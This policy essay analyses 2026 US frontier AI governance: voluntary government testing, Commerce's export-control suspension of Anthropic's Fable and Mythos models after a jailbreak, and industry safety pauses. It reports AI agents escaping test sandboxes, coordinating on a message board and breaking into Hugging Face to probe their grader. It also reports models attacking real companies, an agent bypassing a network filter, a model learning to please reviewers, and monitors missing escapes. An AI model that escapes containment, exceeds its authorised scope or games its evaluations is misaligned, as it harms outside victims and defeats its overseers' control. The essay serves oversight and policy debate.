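Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model emerging in the state laws, while Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate so far. The thresholds and most of the duties match, and a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. AI companies complain that they will have to follow separate rules in every state. If all three states want quarterly summaries of internal use, a company will have to send 12 a year, but probably with much the same text, which is a small burden for a company with revenue above $500 million.

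The states have also limited some duplication. Illinois has barred its cities and counties from making their own AI rules. New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, if one exists, provided they send the state a copy. It has no similar arrangement for reports made under California's law. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so a developer might be able to use one audit for both Illinois and California.

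The complaint would be more convincing if California adopted its experts' proposals. A developer might then need one auditor of its own choosing for Illinois and another assigned by California, and two states could demand incompatible safeguards for the same model. A single federal law would solve this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. But some federal plans would override the state laws without adding duties of their own, which would remove the duty to report incidents and the only compulsory audit.

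## Voluntary government testing and federal control of releases, 2023 to August 2026

The federal government briefly required reports from AI developers before any state had a frontier AI law. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and report the results of their safety tests. The developer of the trillion-parameter model from the first section would have had to report its plans, but could have started training without waiting for an answer.

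Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 his officials proposed making the reports quarterly, but they never completed the rule. Congress had never put the reporting duty into law, so President Trump was able to end it by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) describes as a commitment to American dominance in AI. In it, he asked his advisers for an action plan but required no reports from developers.

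### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing continued after the change of US president. Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon created a body with the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

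OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on 5 May 2026.

Under the newer agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. Testing these versions shows what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards, whereas testing the public version mostly shows how well the safeguards work.

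The testers publish only some of what they find, and sometimes too late to affect a release. The American and British institutes issued their first joint report in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the company had already been selling for four weeks. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases by using publicly known jailbreaks.

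Neither institute can refuse a release, because no law gives it that power. A developer that dislikes its results can ignore them or stop sharing models. Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by August 2026, so the British institute can't even require a developer to submit a model.

CAISI is also small. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists its budget as $11.0 million, and NIST has requested $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. A letter from members of Congress (ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026) gives $10 million, while the think tank IFP gives $15 million and considers that amount far too little. No official count of CAISI's staff seems to be public. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $11 million would pay for 44 people and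 leave nothing for computing. According to FedScoop (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could use more resources.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It gave the model to a small group of organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. No law required this, so a less cautious company could have put the same model on sale.

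The announcement alarmed officials, and the White House drafted an executive order. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after taking calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The government originally proposed a review period of 90 days, but the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

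The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

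The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait longer. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the benchmark. Hayes and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for a company that stays out and no power to delay a release. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Under the best-known sentence, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't forbid them to use powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers ten days later.

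### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Fable relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything useful. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

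At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, effective immediately, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

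The cause was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises him as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after the company refused. Anthropic mentioned no such request in its statement. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it.

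Anthropic later tested Amazon's examples on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight it tried could write the same exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not restrict because it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the suspension did almost nothing to reduce what attackers could do.

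Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no test that contradicts it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. So the government's own testers may have considered the old safeguards strong, even though their alleged weakness was the justification for the suspension.

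Control by nationality was also poorly suited to the problem. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have gone on using Fable, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic trying to repair it could not. The letter also covered Mythos 5, although the safeguards Amazon had bypassed were Fable's and Mythos was already limited to trusted organisations. By restricting foreign employees, the letter did limit use inside the company, which most frontier AI laws barely regulate, but it did not stop American staff from using the models or training new ones.

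### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

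The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the second provision. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

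More basically, using a model online may not be an export at all. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such use under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

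The government might reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the export rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

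Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of Fable's answers might qualify if they helped build hacking tools. He called the government's authority plausible, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The order probably had a sound legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights, but that basis looks much weaker for the millions of customers who only typed questions.

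No court has decided the matter, and a challenge would be difficult. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A company can usually appeal within the department to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, but he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior. Anthropic could also have applied for the licence.

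Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An unlawful suspension could therefore end before a judge rules on it, and Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

### How the controls ended, and the GPT-5.6 preview

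Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for named organisations to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work on release standards. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

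By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research.

The final letter listed three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that, in the last paragraph, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. The letter includes no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion and is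 hardly neutral, but its reading of the letter is sound.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, partly so that governments have an agreed standard for when to act. It would score four things: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score high on the other two, because anyone can ask a model to repair code. The scale would at least show officials and companies which of these points they disagreed about.

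OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone as planned, although it had received no letter. On 26 June it showed the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government cited no law, published no test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, and did not explain what had changed in those 12 days.

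The voluntary framework was supposed to replace this improvisation. In late July it was still unclear how the review would work or which models it would cover, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained.

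| Step in 2026 | Legal authority | Standard of evidence | Reasons given | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, 5 May | Agreement with each company | None for release, since CAISI only tests | Research and national security | None needed |
| Executive order, 2 June | President's power to direct agencies | Classified cyber benchmark | New security risks from advanced AI | None; the order creates no enforceable rights |
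| Suspension, 12 June | Export-control law | None published | None in the letter | Licence application, appeal within Commerce, narrow court claims |
| Lifting, 30 June | Export-control law | None published | Anthropic's three commitments | None promised if the controls return |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | None cited | None published | None published in detail | None; OpenAI could legally have declined |
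| Voluntary framework, August | Order of 2 June | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Whether this is licensing

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded within days of the suspension that American developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, later made the same argument at length. He thinks the June letter, the GPT-5.6 preview and the secret framework together amount to licensing, because officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

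The government says the scheme is voluntary and the suspension was a separate decision about one risk. Kessler defended the suspension before a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such work. He also said this kind of letter needs no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licences.

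Another of Kessler's answers helps his critics, because a scheme is hard to call voluntary if there is a penalty for staying out of it. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path.

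Even so, the government's decisions were closer to approval than to licensing, because they concerned particular models, not developers. But they lacked the required tests that make approval useful. No general rule requires a developer to wait, either. Fable went on sale without formal permission, and the public evidence of officials holding back a release comes from only two companies. By August the government had an occasional veto, which it could use against any American developer that believed the threat.

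There is a good case for having some power of this kind. InfoQ (2026) reported that Mythos had already found 23,019 problems in software, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. If a jailbreak had really given the public access to those abilities, attackers could have used them within hours, while an ordinary rule takes months to draft and put out for comment. Commerce had no alternative designed for the purpose, and the suspension of an online model is easy to reverse. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible. Conner accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

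The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that all software has flaws that need repair, and that treating each one as a national emergency would give Washington a kill switch for every AI company. That objection goes too far if a flaw unlocks something new and dangerous, but Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's did not. It would have been easy to defend a pause of a few days while CAISI repeated the tests, but not a worldwide suspension of two and a half weeks without written reasons. A clinical hold can be imposed just as quickly, but it requires listed grounds and a written explanation.

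Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the suspension. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, publicly celebrated the suspension, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that Lutnick acted for political reasons, but the government could have answered the suspicion much better if it had written down its evidence and applied the same test to GPT-5.5.

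Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. War on the Rocks published a proposal for such a law. Under it, a review agency would have to prove its case with independently validated findings, its orders would lapse if it missed deadlines, and courts could review its decisions. This process would be slower than a private letter, so the law would also need an emergency power for the first few days. By August, members of Congress had introduced bills to address some of these problems, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but developers still had to guess what the government would accept.

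## Accidents in training and testing, and who could stop the work, summer and autumn 2026

The Commerce Department's letter in June concerned models Anthropic was already offering to customers. The worst accidents of the summer happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were training and testing models, some of which were unavailable outside the companies. No American law required permission for that work, so the companies' staff decided whether to continue it.

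### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack before it decides which safeguards they need. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent (a copy of a model working with its own tools) must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The agents work in sandboxes that are supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI switches off some of its usual safeguards for the test to see everything the model can do.

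According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that an internal service that supplied software also let them leave one another messages and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some was from GPT-5.6.

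METR thinks the break-in was mainly an attempt to find out how ExploitGym scored the agents' answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained them as well. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part. Another hesitated until a different agent posted permission to proceed.

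Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and made repairs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

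Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware of its own role, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests then running. On 20 July it connected those tests to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the research model. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work on that family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

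More alarms alone would not have prevented this accident. The alarm of 27 June worked, and the responders identified the right test but let it continue for another three weeks.

### Four intrusions by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

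Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

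| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| When they happened | July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement |
| When the developer told the victims | 20 July | 27 July, but it had not reached one of them by 30 July |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July |
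| Who stopped the tests | OpenAI's staff, 19 to 20 July | Anthropic's staff, 23 July |

The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that the earliest intrusion went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. A fourth case, from January, supports that complaint. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records for an upcoming review by METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

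Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later re-ran Mythos 5 from midway points in the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated copy of the scenario, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The research model carried on in most re-runs, so it looks lucky that it stopped in the original incident. Anthropic now blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. Regulators who set short reporting deadlines should expect first accounts to need this kind of correction.

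Government testers had a similar accident. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand full records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

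OpenAI chose the dates and questions, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some judgements during drafting. Developers can therefore have some influence over an investigation without making a threat, because they can refuse the next one.

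The larger limitation is that METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. METR could explain what the agents did but could not say whether the people supervising them had followed the company's rules. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months and would also examine whether a developer's repairs address the root causes. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to this. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records beyond the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

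### The rules inside the companies

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual reason for such a condition is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. That is a serious argument, but the condition also makes the commitment weakest when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

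The new policy relies on published plans and risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, partly to coordinate work across the company. In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, which shows that a company can adopt a safeguard and still fail to apply it everywhere it should for 11 months.

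OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. The board, which has a safety committee, can overrule the leaders.

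In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework applies OpenAI's risk procedures to models released outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might evade oversight, so a research model under test could easily fall outside it. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it has published, but has little to enforce where that framework doesn't apply.

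These committees are also remote from the decisions that mattered most in the summer. On-call staff judged on 27 June that the test could continue. The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered, although another team had seen such activity in May. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

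That rule is an improvement because, like a clinical hold, it makes stopping the default when nobody knows what is happening. The 30 minutes are also reasonably short, given METR's finding that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message. But the rule depends on someone classifying the alert as severe, and on 27 June the responders might not have done so.

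Companies in other industries use internal auditors to find out whether staff follow such rules. These employees report directly to the board and have no part in the work they check. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that internal auditors could find ineffective safety procedures, give the board more accurate information and receive reports from whistleblowers. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to make somebody responsible for this kind of assurance, such as a head of internal audit. An auditor who checked every place a filter was supposed to run might have found Anthropic's gap much earlier. But internal audit can't replace outside oversight, because the board decides what to do with the findings and the public may never see them.

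### The pauses and what restarted

Both companies have stopped valuable work without a legal order, and Anthropic had done so before the accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please an imagined reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

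After the intrusions, Anthropic stopped cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training. It had added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the model can act, moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and searched its recent internal test records for escapes. Some training tasks remained on hold until staff could review them. Outside testers had to accept new conditions, such as checking that a task has a solution and stating which systems the model may attack.

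In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (Nolan 2026, *Fortune*). It held back its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. By then it required automated monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests with tools.

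Another accident soon followed the restart. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

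On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to a Reuters summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can therefore withhold its own product because of a bad test result. But shelving a release does not by itself prevent employees from using the model, and the summer's accidents involved models being tested inside the companies.

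In a well-run drug trial, a data monitoring committee usually agrees before the trial starts which results would justify stopping it. For these pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic set many of their conditions for restarting only after the accident, when every week of delay was costing them money. The conditions may have been good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to judge them by.

In early December it was unclear how much of the September pause was still in force. Under an agreement announced in November, METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI therefore seems to have resumed that run or to expect to, but the agreement doesn't show what evidence justified resuming it.

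### A safety case before more training

In late September OpenAI proposed to write safety cases, like those in Belfield's plan, before frontier reinforcement learning continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. Writing them before training continues would fill part of the gap left by most AI laws, which require evidence around the time of release.

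For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that agents will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer would support it with evidence for smaller claims, perhaps that the sandbox contains the agents, that monitors detect an escape, that staff can stop the run in time and that the training does not reward cheating. The Hugging Face records would have contradicted all four of these smaller claims.

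The difficult part is showing that the safeguards don't fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents make 1,000 serious escape attempts during a run. The sandbox stops 99 per cent of them and a monitor catches 95 per cent of the rest:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 undetected escapes

If the agents clever enough to leave the sandbox can also fool the monitor half the time, the answer is

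1,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 5 undetected escapes

The second figure is ten times as high, although neither safeguard looks weak when tested on ordinary attempts. Anthropic found a real example of this problem when it tried some of its new monitors on the old incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour reliably.

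OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is useful evidence, but it concerns an accident the company has already studied in detail. A convincing safety case would also need tests against escapes the monitor's designers had not seen, and it would have to assume that staff sometimes misjudge alarms.

Safety cases have a mixed record elsewhere. Operators of British offshore oil installations have had to write them since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people, and a regulator must accept the case before the installation operates. But the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, and one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people who wrote the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe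 anyway. A developer that wants to resume an expensive training run has a strong reason to make the same assumption, so somebody outside the company should have to accept the argument. No law requires that for AI, and in early December it was unclear whether OpenAI had completed a safety case for its largest run.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The other proposal would let outsiders check such an argument. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. They would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

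Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this. Outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because its causes arose much earlier. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right about that attack because the main model involved was never going to reach a final test before release.

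| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | The company's risks | Employee-like access; METR publishes its assessments |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Training and safety practices | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models undermine attempts to control them | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI: METR | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
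| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with published findings |

METR's team at Anthropic had started work by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture fits that description poorly, because Anthropic will pay it directly and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

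METR is more independent financially, but it is small and close to the industry. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and concludes that METR could not meet the standard of independence expected of an accountant. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that METR's six researchers can audit a whole laboratory, since they could spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Both criticisms are fair, and they are reasons to add people and public funding. Six researchers with deep access should still learn far more than outsiders who see only the released model.

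OpenAI's programme, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo may see relevant code, training data and rewards, and can question versions of a model saved during training. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, though not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also has the right to explain publicly what it could not check, which helps readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

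Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

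An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk freely to staff would have had a fair chance of hearing about the message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May, but one limited to approved employees and agreed questions probably would not have.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three of them in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, any evaluation that relies on interviews would be weaker.

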